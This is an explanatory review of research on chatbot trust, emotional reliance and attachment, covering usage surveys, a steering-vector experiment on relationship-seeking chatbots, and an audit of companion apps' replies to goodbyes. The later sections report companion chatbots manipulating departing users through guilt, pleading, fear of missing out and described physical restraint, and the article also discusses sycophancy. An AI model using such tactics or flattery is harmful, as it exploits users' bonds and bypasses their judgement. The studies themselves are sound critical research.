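# How chatbot safety and security failures affect user trust and emotional reliance

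## What do trust and emotional reliance mean here, and which failures matter?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Early chatbots, such as ELIZA in the 1960s, followed scripts, and users soon reached the limits of what those scripts could handle. Current chatbots run on large language models, which generate text from patterns in very large bodies of writing, and can converse on almost any subject for months. People use them to write code and plan meals, but also tell them about their marriages, illnesses and debts, act on their advice, and sometimes come to think of them as friends. These chatbots can also manipulate users, leak conversations or respond badly to someone who is suicidal.

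Such conversations happen mainly on two kinds of product. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots sold for friendship, romance or support. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle many tasks, but people also use them for support. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), a guide for psychiatric interviews, puts mental health chatbots that deliver structured exercises, such as Woebot and Wysa, in a separate category. It warns against assuming that evidence about one category applies to another. This matters because research on attachment has concentrated on companion apps, while most people who seek support from AI seem to get it from general-purpose assistants.

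The business models also differ. A companion app typically earns its money from individuals who pay for a subscription or extra features because they want the relationship to continue, so the bond is more or less the product. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT to individuals, but its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists enterprise and education products beside the consumer plans, and a company can pay for help with spreadsheets without any emotional bond. The difference is one of degree, since any subscription business gains when customers come back. Some products also fall in between, such as Snapchat's My AI, a social chatbot inside a messaging app that carries advertising.

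### Trust and its grounds

Trust is willingness to depend on a chatbot or its maker when that could turn out badly. The idea comes from a 1995 model of trust in organisations by Mayer and colleagues, which *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) summarises as willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on expectations of what that party will do. Trust in this sense requires risk. Users take a considerable risk when they tell a chatbot about an affair or stop taking a medicine on its advice, but none when they ask for a limerick.

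Researchers usually divide the grounds for trust into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence, such as being able to answer questions about a medicine correctly. Integrity is adherence to acceptable principles, such as giving a true answer when the user would prefer another. Benevolence is concern for the user's interests rather than the maker's sales. A chatbot can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, may seem benevolent but deserve very little trust on grounds of integrity.

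Users judge whether a chatbot is benevolent as well as whether it is able. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. Benevolence also seems to be the ground for trust most closely tied to a human-like manner. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 US Reddit users an AI assistant embedded in a Reddit page and asked them to rate it. Among people who thought the assistant equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human-like also rated it as more benevolent, but not reliably as more able or more principled. Participants gave all these ratings at about the same time after a brief encounter, so the result cannot show that human-likeness produces the trust. It does show why a single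 trust score is a poor measure, because a warm manner could raise the score without changing whether people think the advice is good.

Trust also affects what people disclose. *Trust Formation and Information Disclosure in Generative AI Chatbots for Customer Service* (2026) reports a survey of employees at a French telecommunications company. Those who saw a customer-service chatbot as competent, benevolent and honest were more willing to trust it, and greater willingness to trust went with a stronger intention to share personal information. The survey measured only intentions, and customer service is less intimate than a private late-night conversation, but the result is in the expected direction. It suggests that a leak would harm the most trusting users most, because they would have shared more.

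Calibrated trust matches how reliable and well-intentioned the system and its maker are. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that trust in chatbots forms faster than trust in industrial machinery, and is stronger and less calibrated, because fluent conversation can hide errors and uncertainty that users would otherwise notice. If that is right, a user who trusts a chatbot less after it fails may have corrected a mistake. The damaging cases are those where trust stays high when it should fall, or where a person gives up something that was helping.

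### The chatbot and the company behind it

People can trust a chatbot and distrust its maker. Chiu and Foote (2026), in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, interviewed 15 users of companion apps, most of them on Replika, and repeatedly found this combination. One thought Replika was safer than a friend because there was no risk of it telling anybody. Another said, "It's mostly the company behind it that gives me more privacy concerns". Many withheld photographs or full names, or used false ones, while talking freely about their health and families.

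Chiu and Foote describe this by distinguishing horizontal privacy, which concerns the conversational partner, from vertical privacy, which concerns the institution. On a social network the two are separate, because a friend reads the message and the platform carries it. With a companion app, telling the companion something also tells the company. The users more or less knew this, but several worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would hold too many of them.

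Distrust of a company can also make conversations with its chatbot worse. *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) followed 27 young Swedes and Norwegians who used My AI for four weeks. Nearly all were unsure what data it collected, and many limited what they shared. One complained that the adverts it kept sending showed that "it's all about earning money".

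Interviews and open-ended questionnaires on this scale show that the split exists but give little evidence of how common it is. Larger surveys help somewhat. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's sample, 46% had complete or a lot of trust in the information and advice they get from AI, but only 31% had as much trust that their conversations were private. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed US adults generally, found that about six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Few surveys properly measure trust in both the technology and the companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) does, with one scale for chatbots and other AI technologies and another for the companies. The company scale includes a question on whether the creators of language models put safety over profits.

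### Use, attachment, reliance and harm

Discussions of chatbot "dependence" tend to conflate five things. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them most clearly.

People can use a chatbot often without relying on it emotionally. A student who has ChatGPT summarise lecture notes every evening may feel nothing about it.

Attachment is a felt bond, which can show as distress at losing the chatbot. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees feared losing the record of conversations with a companion they liked. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Researchers disagree about whether such a bond is equivalent to attachment between people. Some chatbots encourage it through relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings,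 disclosing things about themselves and appearing personally invested in the user.

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for emotional support and to regulate one's feelings. A man who talks to a chatbot about a bad shift so he can calm down and sleep relies on it emotionally to some extent, and nothing is wrong with that. He need not be attached to that chatbot, and might switch to another tomorrow.

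Emotional overreliance is reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. An example is a woman who can't decide whether she overreacted in a quarrel without the chatbot's answer, and who has stopped asking her friends. Nguyen and colleagues explain why hours of use can't define overreliance. When people use AI to make decisions, a fairly clear test of overreliance is whether they accepted a wrong output. Comfort has no wrong answer to check against, so Nguyen and colleagues look at the character of the reliance rather than its amount.

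Relational harm is a bad consequence that arises within or through a user's relationship with a chatbot. For example, a woman might come to distrust her own judgement in every quarrel through her conversations with the chatbot. If she tells it about a divorce that it played no part in, the divorce is not relational harm. Overreliance is a way of using the system, and it can occur with or without harm to the user, just as harm can occur without overreliance. In the donated conversations that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, signs of overreliance were far more common than observable harm.

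### Which failures matter

A safety failure occurs when the chatbot behaves harmfully. A security failure occurs when someone gains unauthorized control or access to data. The table applies these terms to manipulation, data exposure and harmful responses, and also includes an event that is not a failure in the usual sense.

| Event | Example | Kind | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | The chatbot makes a user feel guilty for ending a conversation | Safety failure | The words, though often not the pressure in them |
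| Exposure of private data | An outsider reads stored chats in an unprotected database | Security failure | Usually nothing, until a notice or news report |
| Harmful response | The chatbot encourages a user who mentions self-harm | Safety failure | The words, which a person in crisis may take for support |
| Abrupt safety fix or product removal | The maker changes a companion's personality overnight, or closes the app | Neither | The change itself, at once |

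The visibility of a failure matters because users can't react to what they don't notice. This also makes manipulation hard to study. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 35% said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 27% said it at times wants to keep them talking. Such a survey can count only the users who noticed this behavior, not those who mistook flattery for good sense.

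Safety and security failures can overlap. An intruder who gains control of a chatbot, and not only of its records, could make it manipulate users, so a security failure can cause a safety failure. Some privacy complaints, however, involve no security failure. For example, a company may train its models on conversations under terms that permit it, and its users may still feel betrayed and lose trust in the company.

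An abrupt fix or removal counts as a failure here because of how attached users experience it, even if the maker has good reasons, such as protecting those users. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

### How common emotional use is

Published figures run from 35% down to 0.15%, and most of the spread comes from what the researchers counted.

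*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 adults in Britain before an experiment that varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was. A third (33%) said they had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants accounted for 68% of this use, and products designed for companionship for 5%. The sample matched the census, but participants had also agreed to join a month-long chatbot study, so they were probably more comfortable with AI than the general population.

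American figures from 2026 look far lower for adults as a whole. In a February survey of 5,119 adults, reported by Gottfried and colleagues, 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 12% had got emotional support or advice from chatbots and 16% had used them for casual conversation.

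Yet in May 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27% of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users". The share is this large because the survey, which screened about 4,000 people, counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, according to the methodology of *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026). One of these purposes was entertainment, which two thirds of the group reported. About three in ten of the group had used AI to discuss their feelings, and a fifth had turned to it when lonely. Those shares equal 8 or 9% and about 5% of all online adults, so the estimates of emotional use are close to Pew's 10% and 4% despite the different wording and time span.

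Another poll from the same month, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), is harder to reconcile. It found that 35% of US adults had tried a companion app and that 8% called themselves frequent users. But only 8% of the Imagining the Digital Future Center's group, or about 2% of online adults, had used Character.AI in the previous six months. Other apps and one-off trials may account for part of the difference, and some respondents probably counted ChatGPT as a companion.

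None of these surveys measures attachment or overreliance in the population. The closest figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates from the company's own logs that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users given in SiliconANGLE's *more than a million people a week show severe mental distress* (2025). OpenAI calls this attachment, but its criteria describe an exclusive bond at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is closer to overreliance. The figure covers one week and one product, and it depends on people revealing the problem in what they type.

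The 0.15% estimate is also fragile, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measuring rare events can change it a great deal. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would produce two thirds of the 0.15% by itself. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI also says that later estimates might not be comparable with this one.

Counting conversations instead of people raises a similar problem with categories. In August 2026, McBain and colleagues proposed in *JAMA Network Open* that such counts separate crisis exchanges, clinical help-seeking and broad emotional use. The reason, as summarised by the medical information service epocrates, is that a crisis requires reliable detection and escalation, a clinical question requires accuracy and sound referral, and everyday emotional use requires attention to dependence and to whether the chatbot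 suits the user's stage of development.

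## How does emotional reliance on a chatbot develop?

Emotional reliance can begin with everyday tasks. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes a 44-year-old woman, under the name Vera, who began using AI in 2023 to count the calories in her dogs' food and write short poems. By November 2025 she was in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude. She had not looked for a companion, and said "it just kind of happened".

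People may not notice their growing emotional reliance on a chatbot. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites research on students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversation logs, while only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. A broad definition of companionship-style behaviour may explain part of that gap. Still, a survey that asks people why they use a chatbot will probably miss many who are in the early stages of reliance.

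Six things seem to move people from casual use towards reliance: the chatbot is always available, it responds attentively, it behaves in human-like ways, it remembers them, they disclose more and more to it, and they keep coming back. These overlap, and nobody has shown that they happen in a fixed order. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Availability, responsiveness and disclosure

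*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) gives the fullest account of how people experience the early steps. Its 24 participants were adults who already used generative AI for emotional support at least weekly and were not taking mental health medication. For two weeks, they filled in a diary form after each supportive conversation, producing 92 entries. They also shared 75 chat transcripts, and each gave an interview.

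All 24 participants mentioned convenience as a reason for relying on AI. Many valued being able to talk when no person was available, and one wrote in her diary that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". *Human 2.0* summarises a study of Replika users, including 21 interviews, in which constant availability was also one of four themes. These accounts are good evidence of why people turn to a chatbot, since people generally know their own reasons, but much weaker evidence that availability causes reliance. To test that, researchers would have to vary availability, for example by closing the chatbot at midnight for half of its users.

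In *Tool or Companion*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) present a hypothesis about how availability could have this effect. They start from the idea that people use the company of others to regulate stress and effort. If someone gets used to a partner that is always there and never needs anything in return, human company may start to seem like hard work. They call this "asymmetric coregulation".

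People may become more attached to a chatbot that seems responsive. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* (Lan, Liu and Chen, 2026) surveyed 538 Chinese students who used conversational AI for learning support. Students who found the AI more responsive also reported more attachment to it and more trust in it. But the responsiveness scale covered efficiency, prompt feedback and help with tasks, so the result is little evidence of whether feeling emotionally understood has the same effect. Sycophancy can also make a reply feel attentive.

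The argument about disclosure comes from social penetration theory, a theory of human relationships which holds that people grow closer as they share personal information, and share more as they grow closer. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, apply it to chatbots and note that users often tell chatbots things they would not tell another person. Disclosure is easy to observe, but it is harder to establish whether it deepens the bond, because people who already feel close to a chatbot will disclose more anyway.

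These steps lead to more reliance in some people than in others. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and tested whether loneliness predicts intimacy with the companion, and whether the strength of that link depends on the user's attachment style and age. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a questionnaire study in which people who worry about rejection in their human relationships reported more problematic chatbot use, partly through a stronger bond with the AI and especially if they tended to see it as human-like. Both studies measured participants only once, so although loneliness may lead people to seek intimacy with a chatbot, the chatbot may also have added to their loneliness.

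### What changes when a chatbot seeks a relationship

The evidence for human-like cues, memory and repeated use is stronger because Kirk and colleagues varied all three in their British experiment. They randomised human-like cues and memory, and compared repeated use with a single session across two separate trials.

Kirk and colleagues controlled the human-like cues with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers before the model produces its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's replies towards some trait. The team trained its vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Adding the vector made relationship-seeking replies more probable, and subtracting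 it made relationship-avoiding replies more probable.

After training, they kept the vector v fixed and varied only a multiplier, λ, so that each activation a became a + λv. With λ at 0, the model (Meta's Llama-3.1-70B) behaved normally. At +1 it was most relationship-seeking, even joking and claiming lived experience, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

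The researchers steered the model with a vector because users can talk a model out of a simpler instruction such as "be friendly". When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, instructed models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that participants saw more relationship-seeking as λ rose, while the replies stayed coherent. But sycophancy also rose steeply with λ, so flattery may account for some of the effects.

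In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up and 1,996 completed at least one session. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to either emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

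The table compares all the relationship-seeking settings (λ above 0) with all the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. Every item used a scale from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | about +11 points |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | about +4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.22, not distinguishable from zero |
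| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended ("separation distress") | +6.04 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal things | +2.47 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool | +14.48 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

Because the study assigned chatbots at random, these differences are good evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour strengthens the bond users feel. It seems to increase reliance much less, as the effect on the reliance score was barely statistically significant. That score is also broader than emotional reliance, because it combined wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or advice.

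Conversation topic mattered more for reliance. People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, and the gap widened over the month. The gap in comfort with disclosure more than doubled, from 4.15 points to 9.26. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the disclosure step, though the comparison somewhat overstates the support for it, because someone who spent a month discussing pensions policy received little advice to act on. Participants were fairly comfortable disclosing things whatever the setting (68.2 out of 100 on average), so people do not seem to need a warm chatbot before they will confide in it.

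Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting (λ = +0.5) and fell at +1, where the claims of feeling and experience may have seemed excessive. Commercial chatbots appear to be approaching the peak. Kirk and colleagues had another model score the replies of 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model scored the equivalent of λ = 0.28. Those scores came from single replies to test prompts, and a chatbot could behave differently after weeks of conversation with the same person.

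In the experiment, people clearly noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but memory had mostly null effects on how engaging they found it and how attached they became. It made them see the AI as slightly more of a friend, by about 3 points. These small effects are surprising because Volpato and colleagues' participants described familiarity, built up as the AI's responses became more personal, as an important source of trust. Memory may have added little because a relationship-seeking chatbot feels personal anyway. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with the relationship-seeking versions rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them. Or a month of short conversations may give a chatbot too little worth remembering. The experiment doesn't show how memory affects people when a companion chatbot has stored two years of information about their lives.

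Repeated use seemed to matter. After a single session, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on people's intentions to seek AI companionship a month later, but after a month of sessions it did. At the end of each trial, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. In the four-week trial 44% did, about twice the odds in the single-session trial. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so this last comparison is weaker than the others.

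Hwang and colleagues had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw the chatbot quite differently from their own companions. From the third week, their views of the two began to converge, and how they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new one. Some of what looks like a bond with a particular product may therefore be a way of relating that users bring with them. Because all the participants already had companions, the study cannot show how a first companion becomes important to someone.

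### The effect on wellbeing after four weeks

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connectedness and general wellbeing before and after the month, and combined them into separate scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on either. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but very small average effects. People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, by 2.53 points more than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this effect shrank over the month.

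The null result compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so it doesn't show that using a chatbot has no effect. The nearest comparison for that is with people who had a single session. Compared with them, a month of emotional conversations made no difference to emotional health, while a month of political conversations was associated with a small improvement. Within the four-week trial, people who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that might have done more good spent on something else. That is plausible, but the effect is small and part of the evidence compares groups that were not randomised, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

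The researchers also did not focus on isolated people seeking comfort. An average near zero can occur when some people gain and others lose.

### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from motivation research between "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction wanting can persist without liking, as when a gambler keeps returning to a machine he no longer enjoys. The researchers used ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was to measure liking, and sadness at the end of the week's conversations (separation distress) to measure wanting. Over four weeks, the special appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots declined while separation distress rose, and the researchers conclude that liking and wanting had begun to diverge.

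The pattern is weaker than the comparison with addiction suggests. Engagement ratings for the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by only 0.17 points a session, or roughly 3 points from the first session to the twentieth, while ratings for the cold chatbots rose by slightly more. So about half of the drop in the gap between them, from 11 points to 4, came from people finding the cold chatbots more engaging over time. At the end, people still found the relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging.

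The evidence on wanting is also hard to interpret. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all the chatbots, and only a little faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Being sad that the conversations were finished "this week" had a different meaning then, and people might give a similar answer at the end of an evening class they had enjoyed well enough. Because the sessions were scheduled and paid, participants also couldn't show wanting in the most obvious way, by using the chatbot more than they had planned to.

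Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Ordinary fluctuations in ratings would produce this pattern in some people, so the difference between conditions is more informative than the total. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. The difference rose to one more for every 11 people when the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional topics and the relationship-avoiding one discussed politics.

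Small average effects can still matter here, because the conversations were short, the model was far less capable than the leading ones of the time, and very large numbers of people use such products. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports another four-week trial, found that people who chose to chat more than the study required reported more emotional dependence. This is consistent with a stronger effect among heavy users. The British experiment supports the fairly modest conclusion that the novelty of a warm chatbot wears off faster than the wish to keep talking to it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the likelier danger for most people is that chatting displaces better uses of their time. They also note that the most relationship-seeking version of the chatbot put people off, which is not how addictive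 drugs usually work.

### Does trust or attachment come first?

Lan and colleagues argue that users may feel attached to a chatbot first and come to trust it because of that bond. Human-like conversation triggers social responses very quickly, while most users have no good way to check how reliable a language model is. The usual account is the reverse, that people become attached to someone after finding that person safe and reliable.

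If a user first comes to trust a chatbot and then forms an emotional bond because of that trust, a serious mistake should weaken the bond. But if the trust grows out of the bond, the user may explain the mistake away.

Lan and colleagues' survey cannot show whether attachment leads to trust or trust leads to attachment. They asked each student about both only once, and their statistical model had attachment leading to trust because they based it on a theory that says so. The two would be correlated in the same way if trust led to attachment. The students were also using AI to study, which is different from confiding in it. The evidence that trust comes first is also correlational. Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite a four-week trial in which people who trusted a chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it, but the trial's researchers did not assign people to trust it.

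Participants in a study by Volpato and colleagues said their trust came partly from familiarity, which builds up through use and could easily grow alongside a bond. It also came from having a nuanced idea of how generative AI works and from knowing that they controlled the conversation, neither of which requires attachment. The AI's personalised, positive and persuasive language also seemed to encourage trust, while making it harder for people to keep in mind that they were talking to a machine. All the participants were already regular users, so their accounts of how their trust began were partly reconstructed.

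Some of the disagreement may come from treating trust in a chatbot's ability and trust in its benevolence as the same thing. Vera presumably trusted Claude's ability to count calories before she felt anything for it, but belief in a chatbot's benevolence seems more likely to follow from a bond. Two findings fit this reading. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking made people feel much better understood but did not make them think the chatbot was more helpful, and Mao and colleagues found a link between human-likeness and perceived benevolence. None of these studies was designed to test the sequence. A proper test would track both kinds of trust and the strength of the bond from a person's first week with a chatbot, or change one of them experimentally and see whether the others changed too.

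### Is "attachment" the right word?

In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to them as a safe haven in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and feels distress at separation. A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, assessed 12 studies of robots and chatbots against these criteria. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports the review's conclusion that people form personally meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review describes a wide spectrum of involvement rather than a single progression from warm feelings to disorder.

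This narrative review is not presented as exhaustive, its original search records no longer exist, and it covers work only up to 2025. Its conclusion that the evidence falls short also leaves open whether better studies would find attachment. But its standard is useful for judging Kirk and colleagues' experiment, which measured separation distress with a single statement and came close to measuring use of the chatbot as a safe haven with a question about wanting to discuss problems. The experiment did not measure whether anyone used the chatbot as a secure base, for instance by taking on something difficult at work because they knew they could talk to it afterwards.

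The Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas takes the opposing view. According to a summary by the university's D3 research institute, he argues that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant access, steady affirmation and personalised replies with very little risk of rejection. Unlike celebrities, who cannot answer their fans, chatbots reply every time. De Freitas does not consider this attachment harmful in itself, and he distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that causes anxiety, for example when a companion becomes inconsistent. Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite other recent work that also omits the secure base but finds the other three classic signs of attachment in users: seeking closeness, using the AI as a safe haven, and distress at separation.

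Other papers have tried to redefine or rename people's bonds with chatbots. *Human-AI attachment* (2026), a theoretical article, keeps the word "attachment" but defines the bond as one-way. *What is Digital Attachment* proposes a separate term so that researchers can avoid dismissing these bonds as addiction or romanticising them as harmless company. Both papers are about terminology, and neither shows how the bonds affect people.

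Calling reliance an "addiction" requires more evidence, because the word implies that someone has lost control of the habit, lets it crowd out other parts of life, or continues despite real harm. Shen (2026), who studied users' own accounts of chatbot addiction, acknowledges critics who see too little evidence of such consequences, but also warns against leaving real problems undiagnosed. The questionnaires make this dispute harder to resolve. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that scales borrowed from behavioural addiction, with items on craving and withdrawal, can confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. For example, a student who panics when ChatGPT goes down the night before a deadline could score highly on withdrawal without being emotionally attached to it.

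## When does manipulation cost a chatbot its users' trust?

People who feel a bond with a chatbot may find it harder to end a conversation or doubt the chatbot's advice, and some chatbots exploit this. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for example through guilt, curiosity or the wish for approval, instead of offering reasons to weigh. A companion chatbot that pleads with a user not to log off is manipulative. A chatbot that tells a woman she was right in a quarrel because that is what she hopes to hear is often manipulative too.

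People tend to notice and dislike a chatbot's pleading, but they usually welcome its flattery and trust it more as a result. If this pattern holds generally, losing trust protects users from the cruder tactics but does little against the rest.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), provides the most detailed evidence on the cruder tactics. They studied goodbyes because someone who says goodbye clearly wants to end the conversation. To measure how often people say goodbye to chatbots, they searched three sets of conversations for 60 common expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellbeing app Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 from an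 earlier experiment on loneliness.

Longer conversations contained goodbyes more often, and in some groups of the longest conversations, more than half contained one. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. Length alone may explain part of the pattern, since the researchers searched whole conversations and a longer one has more chances to contain a matching phrase. Still, goodbyes are common enough for an app to detect many departures before they happen.

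The researchers then audited 1,200 farewells, 200 on each of six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish.

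The study's best-known figure, 37%, is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the number was "much, much larger" than the team had expected. The replies came after only four exchanges, so the apps evidently do not reserve these tactics for attached users. The audit cannot show how the same apps treat someone who has talked to one companion for a year.

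Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and, unlike the other five, sold no premium extras at the time. One app is not enough to establish that the business model explains the difference, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them.

De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments. The last two columns of the table show results from two of those experiments. For comparison, people who received an ordinary goodbye sent 0.23 further messages on average, and people who read a neutral goodbye rated their intention to stop using the app at 45.6 out of 100.

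| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
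| Physical or coercive restraint | The companion describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the previous topic | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

### Why people stayed

More than 3,300 US adults took part in the experiments. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which the researchers had built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to say goodbye, and randomly assigned each person to receive either an ordinary farewell or one of the five tactics. Participants could end the conversation with a prominent button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

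All five tactics kept people longer. Fear of missing out worked best, raising the average time spent after the goodbye from 16 seconds to 98 and the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60. De Freitas and colleagues describe the effect as an increase of up to 14-fold, but the multiple is large because hardly anyone stayed after an ordinary goodbye. The best tactic kept people only about 80 seconds longer on average. The participants were also leaving because the session was over. The tactics would probably work less well on people who had somewhere to be, and might work better on people with free time.

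People might have stayed because the conversation had become more fun, in which case "manipulation" would be a harsh word for it. To check this, the researchers asked participants how much enjoyment, curiosity, guilt and anger they had felt right after the companion's reply. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of a tactic's effect came through each feeling, based on whether the tactic raised that feeling and whether people who felt it more stayed longer or wrote more.

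Curiosity helped explain why fear of missing out increased the time users spent and the number of messages and words they wrote. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time. This pattern fits brief bursts of complaint. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects.

The transcripts suggest that politeness also kept some people in the conversation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. The companion that described grabbing the participant by the arm drew the most hostility ("Are you threatening me?"), yet one participant responded to it by offering to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". The questionnaire didn't measure politeness, so the analysis of anger and curiosity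 probably leaves out one reason people stayed.

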